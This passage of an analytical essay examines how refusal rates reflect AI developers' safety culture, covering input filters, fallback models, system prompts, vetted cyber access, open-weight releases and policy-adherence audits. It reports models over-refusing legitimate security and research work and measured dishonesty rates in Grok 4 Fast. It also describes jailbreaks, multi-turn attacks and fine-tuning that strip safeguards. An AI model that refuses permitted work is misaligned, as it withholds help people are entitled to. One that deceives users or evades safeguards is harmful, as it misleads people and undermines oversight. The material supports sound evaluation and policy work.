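R = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − m)

If f is 0.90 and m is 0.30, the filter stops 90 of every 100 harmful prompts, the model refuses 3 of the remaining 10, and 7 get an answer. R is therefore 0.93. Another developer might use no filter and train its model to refuse 93% of harmful prompts. An outside tester would give both services the same score. But if someone used the first model without its filter, which publishing the weights would allow, its refusal rate would fall to 0.30, while the other model's would stay at 0.93.

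The fall to 0.30 assumes the model would refuse the blocked prompts as often as those that get through. This is probably too pessimistic, because a filter tends to catch the most blatant prompts, which the model is also most likely to refuse. If it would refuse 60% of the blocked prompts, the rate without the filter would be 0.57. Only a test with the filter switched off can show the actual rate.

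Filters block harmless prompts too. If a filter wrongly stops 5% of them and the model refuses 2% of the rest, users face an over-refusal rate of 6.9%, and retraining the model cannot bring it below 5%.

Some developers don't return a refusal when the filter triggers, but pass the prompt to a less capable model. This is called fallback. If b is the share of blocked prompts that the backup model refuses, the total becomes:

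R = fb + (1 − f)m

If b is 0.50 and the other numbers stay the same, R is 0.48. The same weights behind the same filter would refuse 93% of harmful prompts in an app without fallback and 48% in an app with it. The lower rate isn't necessarily worse, since a weaker model's help may be of little use to an attacker.

### Grok 4 and its instructions

xAI tested Grok 4 on two routes, the web app and the API (the interface through which businesses connect their own software to a model). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered, out of thousands in six languages. To two decimal places, it was 0.00 on both routes. When the user's message contained a jailbreak, it was 0.00 through the API and 0.01 on the web. A jailbreak in the system message raised the API figure to 0.01. xAI didn't run that test on the web, where users can't write a system message.

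The figures that make the two routes look equally safe describe Grok 4 together with its instructions. xAI puts its refusal policy in the system prompt and reports that the model refuses "far more" harmful requests with the policy there. The card gives no figure for Grok 4 without the policy, so readers can't work out how much of the result comes from the weights. xAI's input filters also ran on both routes. In LatchBio's test, Grok 4.6 wrote nearly all of its refusals itself, but even refusals like these may depend on a system prompt that the tester never sees.

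xAI does report the effect of a prompt change for the smaller Grok 4 Fast, though on honesty rather than refusals. With xAI's deployed prompt, the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK test was 47%. It fell to 21% when xAI added a line telling the model to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. When the model answered without reasoning first, the same line lowered the rate only from 63% to 54%.

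xAI left the line out of the deployed prompt and advised developers who need a truthful model to add it themselves. Grok 4's prompt, by contrast, did include an instruction to be honest. Anyone who compares Grok 4's dishonesty rate of 43% with Grok 4 Fast's 47% is therefore comparing two prompts as well as two models, and with the extra line the smaller model would have come out well ahead. It is fair to ask why xAI left out a sentence that more than halved dishonesty.

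A business that uses Grok 4 Fast can add its own restrictions but can't delete xAI's safety reminder, because xAI puts the customer's system message after the reminder.

### One Claude model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier language models, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). The Glasswing partners got the model without the cybersecurity filters. In its launch post, Anthropic also said it planned a version for selected biology researchers that would keep the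 cybersecurity filters but remove the biology and chemistry ones.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 behave very differently on hacking tasks. Anthropic tested them on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained the ability to run arbitrary code in more than half of the 41 test environments. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but only after 27 turns on average, so a tester who looked only at the first few replies could have concluded that there was no filter.

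Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not clearly differ on ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic measured the share of answers that did not facilitate harm, counting safe alternatives as well as refusals. Through the API without a system prompt, the share was 96.94% for Fable 5 and 97.09% for Mythos 5, with margins of about 0.2 points. The two models would score about the same on a general safety benchmark, although only one of them will write exploits.

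Fable 5's behaviour also depends on where someone uses it. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Through the main API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal, but customers can opt in to having another model answer instead. If a tester asks Fable 5 a hacking question in the app and gets an answer, Opus 4.8 may have written it.

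The successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share one set of weights. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for these models compares several Claude models on the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai, the consumer site, with its usual system prompt. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production filters, so the difference between the model's API and claude.ai results should come from the system prompt.

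| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, API | Harmless answers to harmful requests, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 gives harmful answers about eleven times as often on the API (5.33%) as on claude.ai (0.47%). It is the worst of the four models on the API and almost level with the best on claude.ai. A tester would rank it below Opus 5 on the API but above it on the website. The gap between its two rates, 4.9 points, is about twice the gap between the best and worst models on the API.

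Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly, and many people who work with drug users would approve of this one. The difference on child safety is harder to explain by strict grading. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases on the API and in all cases on claude.ai. Anthropic encourages businesses to write similar safeguards into their own system prompts, so part of the protection depends on customers, who may not add them.

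### OpenAI's versions for security professionals

People who defend computer systems often have to do what attackers do, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, a programme that places fewer restrictions on approved security workers than on the public.

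OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen for cyber misuse. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse fewer risky requests. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

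The filters made little difference here. If we count every request that Sol did not complete as a refusal, m is 0.98 and R is 0.985, so the formula gives an f of 0.25. Sol itself refused 98% of the requests, and the filters stopped about a quarter of the remaining 2%. That quarter is uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't say how many requests it used, and half a percentage point may be only a handful of them.

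The increase to 95.0% came from further training, so GPT-5.6-Cyber is, strictly speaking, a different set of weights. But OpenAI published all three figures on the same day. A ranking by refusals would put OpenAI near the top if the tester used Sol and near the bottom if they used GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the general version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". It will review code for weaknesses and write patches, but it won't write a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A test of over-refusal on ordinary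 programming could therefore include refusals caused by the cyber safeguards.

At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber for selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI figures in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) show that this model completed 95% of the tasks on a benchmark of remote attacks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them. Even for vetted users, the refusal rate on these tasks may range from almost zero to 100%, depending on the model.

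Astra can also treat two members of the public differently. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of questions about weapons from one account looks a lot like a high-risk user. If OpenAI flags the account, the tester will measure a stricter Astra than most people use.

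### What a tester should record

A published refusal rate should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The tester should name the route, including the app or API, any third-party host and the account's tier, and should give the full system prompt or say that the developer may have added a hidden one. The tester should also list the active filters, as far as outsiders can know them. Counting blocked requests separately from refusals the model wrote helps because the two counts give f and m. Where fallback is possible, the tester should note which model produced each answer.

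The date matters because developers change these settings without changing the weights. Anthropic published its first system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had revised how one of the new filters behaved. It later let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters had often blocked. The published share of harmful requests that Fable 5 answered harmlessly on claude.ai also rose, from 98.51% in the June card to 99.54% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests, but the API figure stayed at 96.94%, so the cause was probably specific to claude.ai, such as the system prompt or the filters.

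Testing every company through the same kind of route helps, but each route can skew the results. Testing the bare API makes a developer look worse if it puts its safeguards in the app's system prompt, and testing the app doesn't show what a business customer could get the model to do. Running the same prompts on both would show how much of a company's score depends on the route.

### Do the checks show care?

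I agree with the objection that these differences shouldn't be corrected for, because a safety culture consists largely of decisions like OpenAI's about who may use a model that writes exploits and what they must prove first. OpenAI's checks are a good example of compensating safeguards. The company verifies the identity of Daybreak users, monitors them, restricts what they may do and makes them sign legal attestations. Since September 2026 it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, although some business customers would surely prefer it not to.

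But this evidence is in the access rules, not the refusal rate. GPT-5.6-Cyber would still complete 95.0% of the requests in OpenAI's test if OpenAI sold it without vetting buyers, so an assessor who wants to give credit for vetting has to examine the vetting itself.

Outsiders can see the requirements but little of how OpenAI applies them. According to Fortune (2026), Astra's first testers included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI limits the programme to systems that users own, operate or have permission to test, but how reliable a promise to respect that limit is depends on how well use is monitored. In one of OpenAI's own examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber helps to get around a Mac's password store and decrypt browser cookies, which would also be useful to a thief. The share of applicants OpenAI turns away, or the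 number of accounts it closes for misuse, would be better evidence than a list of requirements.

OpenAI also sets the rules largely at its own discretion. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, governs how capable a model is and not who gets to use it. OpenAI has a commercial reason to offer a permissive version. According to Fortune, it regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. Vetted access serves both safety and sales, so it reveals less about OpenAI's priorities than a decision where the two conflict would.

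Anthropic faced such a conflict when it launched Fable 5. It wanted to release the model soon, but its filters could not yet separate dangerous science from ordinary science very well. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate researchers. That was a cautious way to launch quickly, but the company could also have waited. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was still testing the cyber filters when Fable 5 was released. Within hours, it had found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic published these findings in the system card.

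## How should a developer be judged when users can remove a model's safeguards?

When the UK AI Security Institute found ways around Fable 5's cyber filters, Anthropic could still improve the filters because people use the model through servers it controls. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up that option. Anyone can download the weights, run them elsewhere and train away the refusals, usually without the company finding out. An assessor therefore has to decide how much credit such refusals deserve and what else a careful company could have done before publishing.

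### What publishing the weights changes

Anyone who runs a model's weights on their own machine can leave out its filters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think publishing filters with a model can still be very valuable. Most people who build on the model mean no harm, and a ready-made filter saves them from writing their own.

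The refusals a developer trains into a model come with the weights, but further training can remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, even the most durable defences fail within several hundred training steps (small adjustments to the weights) when independent teams attack them. Thousands of downloadable text models have already been trained specifically to drop their safeguards. Training a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose also sometimes weakens its refusals by accident.

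Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove a model's safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. But one capable team can strip them and upload the result for everyone else to use, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. It adds that the largest models are harder to misuse because running and retraining them takes expensive hardware.

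A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer also loses the ability to watch for misuse and close accounts, so it has to take nearly all of its precautions before the release.

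### Three things to measure

An assessor can measure how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests as shipped, how often it refuses them after someone has modified it, and how much harmful work it can do once it no longer refuses. These can give very different pictures of the same model. If a model refuses a share s of harmful tasks and can do a share k of them when it tries, the share it completes is

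(1 − s)k

This assumes that the model refuses the tasks it can do as often as those it can't. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Refuses as shipped | Refuses after modification | Can do when it tries | Completes as shipped | Completes after modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 58.8% |
| B | 40% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Model A is safer than the other model when used as released, but far more dangerous once someone modifies it. An ordinary refusal test would detect only A's advantage. The refusal rate after modification doesn't distinguish the two models, and it probably wouldn't distinguish most real models either, because current defences fail so easily.

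OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how large the change can be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. They then trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests, and after further training in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

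### Open weights don't explain a low refusal rate

A developer can train a model to refuse requests before release, even though users can remove those refusals afterward. Open-weight models appear at both the top and bottom of published tables. In the *AI Safety Index*, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the best AIR-Bench score and Mistral's Large 3 has the worst, and both are open-weight. In RefusalBench, Mistral's model again refused least, while Kimi K2.6, also open-weight, refused most.

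Publishing weights doesn't excuse a developer whose model, like Mistral's, accepts plainly harmful requests as shipped. Many people will use the model unmodified, in apps built by small companies that never thought about weapons or suicide, and the original refusals are often their only protection. Mistral may have thought it pointless to train refusals that any attacker can remove, but that reasoning overlooks the people who use the model as shipped.

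A model's refusal rate at release hardly matters for attackers with skill and money. A developer worried about them has to find out what its model can do without refusals.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than most attackers could manage.

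The researchers removed the model's refusals, which left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version to do well in biology with the help of a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

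The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on four other tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks. On those tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model with the same kind of browsing. Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved little. The model still scored below o3 and failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it received hints.

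Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, but would not advance the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study is good evidence of care because its result could have been unfavorable. Wallace and colleagues trained the strongest version they could, and a model that did much better than o3 would have been awkward to publish. They also tested the other open models without such training. This underestimates what an attacker could make of those models and so exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds, which is the right way for a safety test to err.

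The team admits most of the study's weaknesses. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI also ran most of the tests, chose the comparison and made the decision. The result was reassuring largely because gpt-oss is weaker than o3. A careless company with an equally weak model would have got the same result if it had run the tests, so OpenAI deserves credit for running them rather than for the result.

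#### The trouble with "no worse than what exists"

Much of OpenAI's reasoning concerned marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available.

The standard gets weaker over many releases. If each developer accepts a model that scores four points above the best open model available, then after five releases the best open model scores 20 points higher, and every developer has passed its own test. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk too. A company that relies only on the marginal argument lets its least careful competitor set its standard, which is some evidence of how much weight it gives safety.

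### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals can be removed so easily, a developer could instead try to make a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. In 2024, much of the research aimed at safeguards that would survive later training. One well-known method, TAR, trained a model against simulated tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests found TAR held up poorly against retraining and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still lists TAR among the promising approaches, though it describes such methods as early-stage.

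O'Brien and colleagues tried removing the knowledge before the model could learn it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. In the strict version, the team deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

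The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did no worse on unrelated subjects. The team then trained them on biothreat-related text, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of this training, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this result as a reason to favour filtering, but notes that researchers still can't rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour after realistic tampering.

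#### How much protection this gives

Ten thousand steps is a modest amount of training. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text to train on might slow an attacker down, but the researchers say it is unclear how much. O'Brien and Casper led both papers, so this is a frank assessment of their own work.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information there, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Another defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but no defence the team tested held up against retraining combined with supplied text.

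The experiment was also small by current standards. The unfiltered model scored only 50% on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing would give 25%, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partly filtering training data achieves little. OpenAI filtered the data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. Halving a dataset probably leaves most of the important facts in it. An assessor who reads that a company "filtered its training data" should therefore ask how much it removed and whether anyone measured the effect.

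### What other developers did before release

Few makers of open models had reported anything comparable by late 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten popular model families released that year, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, in some cases in only a sentence or two. None of it mentioned a staged release or training to resist tampering, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of a tampered version.

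This survey counts only what developers wrote down, and Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have taken steps they didn't report. But writing up a test takes much less work than running it, and a company with good results would normally want to publish them.

They also looked at image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only the reports on FLUX and Wan mentioned selecting training data for safety. This is worse than the record on text models because modified open image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, while the biological attacks that OpenAI tested for are still hypothetical.

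#### Inkling

Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has since published a test like OpenAI's. It released its Inkling model in July 2026. The model's weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to release its models' weights. It trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open models do. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.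 None found a meaningful increase in risk over other open models.

Thinking Machines accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model, which is more candid than quoting a high refusal rate. It also held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. But it reported the tests' conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the modified models came to a worrying result. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. Thinking Machines also relied heavily on the marginal argument, and every open release since gpt-oss had helped to raise the baseline it used.

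Inkling's refusals as shipped are also doubtful evidence of Thinking Machines' culture because some of them may come from other companies' models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai faced a harder decision with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, because the model was unusually good at hacking. *GLM-5.3*, the model card, reports that it solved 105 of 869 exploit-writing tasks within two hours. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, solved 29 and Kimi K3 solved 36. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, about the same as the closed models Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). Z.ai could hardly have claimed that a model with comparable exploit-writing skills was already available for download.

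Z.ai postponed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, before Z.ai released it. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't entirely detached, but the delay did put Z.ai at a disadvantage in a market where rivals release models every few weeks.

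What the two weeks achieved is less clear. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai added safeguards to reject malicious requests and reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Both measures make sense while Z.ai hosts the model. Once the weights are public, an attacker can train away the refusals, and reserving a feature for partners works only if the published weights lack the capability that the feature uses. Two weeks would also be far too short to retrain such a large model on filtered data.

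Filtering might not have helped much anyway, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and Z.ai attributes all the gains to later training. The card describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if practice at finding flaws also taught the model to exploit them. Still, Z.ai could have left that practice out of a model it meant to publish.

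Z.ai did more for defenders. According to eWeek, it published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. This compensating safeguard still works after the weights are released, if the people running the affected software install the repairs.

The three releases compare as follows.

| Model | Test with refusals trained away | Outside testers | What the developer published |
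|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Biology and hacking | SecureBio | Scores, methods in outline, and limitations |
| Inkling | Weapons and hacking | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | Conclusions without scores |
| GLM-5.3 | None in the model card | Vetted security partners | Scores for hacking ability |

On this evidence, OpenAI tested most openly, and Z.ai had the most dangerous model to test. Tse and colleagues now call testing under hostile retraining a "necessary step" before an open release. Z.ai helped write that sentence after it released GLM-5.3 in August, so it would be unfair to judge that release by it. The company's next open model will better show whether it is committed to such testing.

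### Open and closed models from one company

Some companies release both kinds of model. Comparing the two within one company is a way to estimate the effect of release mode, because the leaders, many of the staff and the general attitude to safety are the same.

OpenAI provides the closest match between open and closed models. Its released models always refused the questions about biological threats, so they scored about zero. On the hacking tests, the open model, gpt-oss, never refused, and the closed model, o3, refused 0.7% of the time. Release mode therefore seems to have made almost no difference to how often OpenAI's models refused as shipped, at least on these two sets of questions. If that held elsewhere, an assessor could compare open and closed models' refusal rates as shipped without correcting for release mode.

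Comparing a company's open and closed models can't show whether its safety culture is good, because the same culture produced both. The comparison also assumes that the company takes equal care over both models. A company might assign its best safety staff to the closed model and release the open one mainly as a contribution to research, and that difference would be worth knowing about.

Differences in model size also make it harder to judge a developer's care. Casper and colleagues found at most three sentences on safe training data in the report on Google's open Gemma 3, and no mention of tampering tests. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues note Google's warning that its closed Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon lead to a model that could give novices dangerous help. Gemma is much smaller than Gemini and presumably much less useful to an attacker, so this contrast does not necessarily show that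 Google is less careful with its open models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so a company would be right to put more effort into testing them.

The main problem with comparing Meta's open and closed models is that they were released so far apart. Llama 3.3, an open model from December 2024, refused almost none of RefusalBench's plainly harmful controls. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is closed. If Muse Spark refused all of those controls, the improvement could come from the change in release mode, sixteen months of progress in training methods, or the scandal over Meta's chatbots and children. Separating these explanations would require an open and a closed model of similar size from the same few months, which is roughly what OpenAI had with gpt-oss and o4-mini.

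### Is it careless to publish weights at all?

Some people think that publishing a model whose safeguards users can remove proves that the developer has a poor safety culture, however the model was tested beforehand. Others consider it one of the most responsible things a developer can do.

Thinking Machines argues that people should be able to inspect and change the assumptions built into the models they use, and that without openness a few companies would hold most of the expertise. It points out that researchers discovered how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights. Tse and colleagues add that hospitals or public bodies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that communities can adapt a model to languages large companies neglect. Both groups have a stake in openness, since Z.ai publishes weights and Thinking Machines sells a service for customising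 models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a more technical argument against restrictions, that keeping weights private doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Many companies with closed models let customers fine-tune them, and researchers have used such a service to remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weakness does remain, but a company that hosts the fine-tuning can watch what customers do and cut them off. Thinking Machines runs such a service and considers it less risky than publishing weights.

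Bengio and colleagues warn that open weights let more people misuse a model without oversight and may help attackers find flaws in similar closed models. CFG, a European think tank, argues in *Can open weight models ever be safe* for stricter conditions on more advanced models and suggests that in future some weights might be released only to verified users. Verified access would keep some of the benefit of openness for researchers but give up the principle that anyone may take part.

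Few of these authors hold an absolute position on open weights. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Casper and colleagues favour a mix of open and closed models and say it is unclear how much risk open ones add.

Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can adapt faster than attackers. A model like GLM-5.3 can find a flaw in a program for its maintainer or for an attacker. The maintainer has to write a fix and get everyone to install it, while the attacker needs only one system that nobody has updated. But defenders with early access can start first, which is the best argument for delaying the release of the weights, even by two weeks. Thinking Machines admits that the net effect is uncertain, and nobody in this dispute has measured it.

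Given this uncertainty, the decision to publish isn't good evidence of a weak culture on its own. The earlier signs of a careful choice, such as written reasons and recorded objections, still apply, but the assessor has to give much more weight to what the company did before release, because the company can't reverse the release and most compensating safeguards become optional for users. An assessor can reasonably give developers of closed models some credit for learning from their mistakes after launch, but developers of open models have to be more careful before release to earn the same credit.

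A company should also decide in advance what test result would make it keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk threshold should be lower than for a closed model, because more people can misuse the same ability and nobody can stop them. But they report that no one has yet set out thresholds specifically for open weights. Thinking Machines has promised to publish its conditions for stopping a release. Unless a company does this, outsiders who know that it tested its model can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

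## Which measured traits still say something about culture?

Product goals, access routes and published weights explain many, but not all, of the differences between models. No developer wants its chatbot to help someone make a nerve agent, and hardly any paying customers want that help. If one company's models keep giving it while its rivals' models don't, the way the company works is probably the cause.

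### A rule for choosing traits

A trait is worth measuring as evidence of a developer's safety culture if it meets three conditions: the bad behaviour serves no product goal or breaks the developer's own rules, avoiding it takes sustained effort, and the tester has compared the models through equivalent access routes.

The developer's own rules matter where a product goal and a safety goal conflict. For example, flattery may keep people using a chatbot, but a developer that has published a rule against it can't defend its model's flattery as part of the product.

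Effort matters because companies can change some scores with very little work. Three sentences in a system prompt made Amazon's Nova Pro refuse most of the biology prompts it had previously answered. A short prompt can't make a model hard to attack, because attackers keep finding new methods and the defences need continued testing and repair.

Tests by the technology company Cisco show why models need to be compared through equivalent routes. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attackers who could adapt over a long conversation got past the safeguards of Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time. With the model's reasoning mode switched on, their success rate was more than 40 percentage points lower. A comparison of one company's model with reasoning on and a rival's with it off would therefore reflect the setting more than the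 companies.

Bad scores on such traits are usually more informative than good ones. Businesses dread an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email, so even a company that cares only about sales will work on that weakness. A bad score is therefore more surprising than a good one. The rule excludes only product explanations, so others, such as how capable the model is, remain possible.

### Keeping to stated policy

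An assessor can allow for differences in product policy by judging each model against its own developer's rules. Suppose a tester sends the same 200 prompts to two models. Developer A's policy forbids answering 100 of them, and its model refuses 90 of those and answers the other 110 prompts. Developer B's policy forbids answering all 200, and its model refuses 160.

| Developer | Prompts its policy forbids | Prompts its model refuses | Raw refusal rate | Share of its policy kept |
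|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 45% | 90% |
| B | 200 | 160 | 80% | 80% |

A follows its own rules more consistently than B, although B's much higher raw refusal rate makes it look far more careful. A's low raw rate comes entirely from its more permissive policy and the ten prompts it should have refused but didn't. A's ten-point lead in following its own rules is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 points.

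#### What the audits found

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) carried out an audit of this kind on real models. It split the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write prompts testing each one, keeping 20 per statement. Each company's model answered the prompts and then judged whether its own answers followed the rule. The premise was that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules as the model itself interprets them. Anthropic's model followed the rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

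Google's figure is the least useful of the three. The audit used rules that DeepMind wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models. If Google has dropped those rules, violations by its models are not evidence of disregard for them.

The judging was also too literal in places. One of OpenAI's rules tells the model to give disclaimers and generic advice in an emergency without being prescriptive. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule. They also chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so a score of 75.9% doesn't mean a quarter of everyday answers broke the rules.

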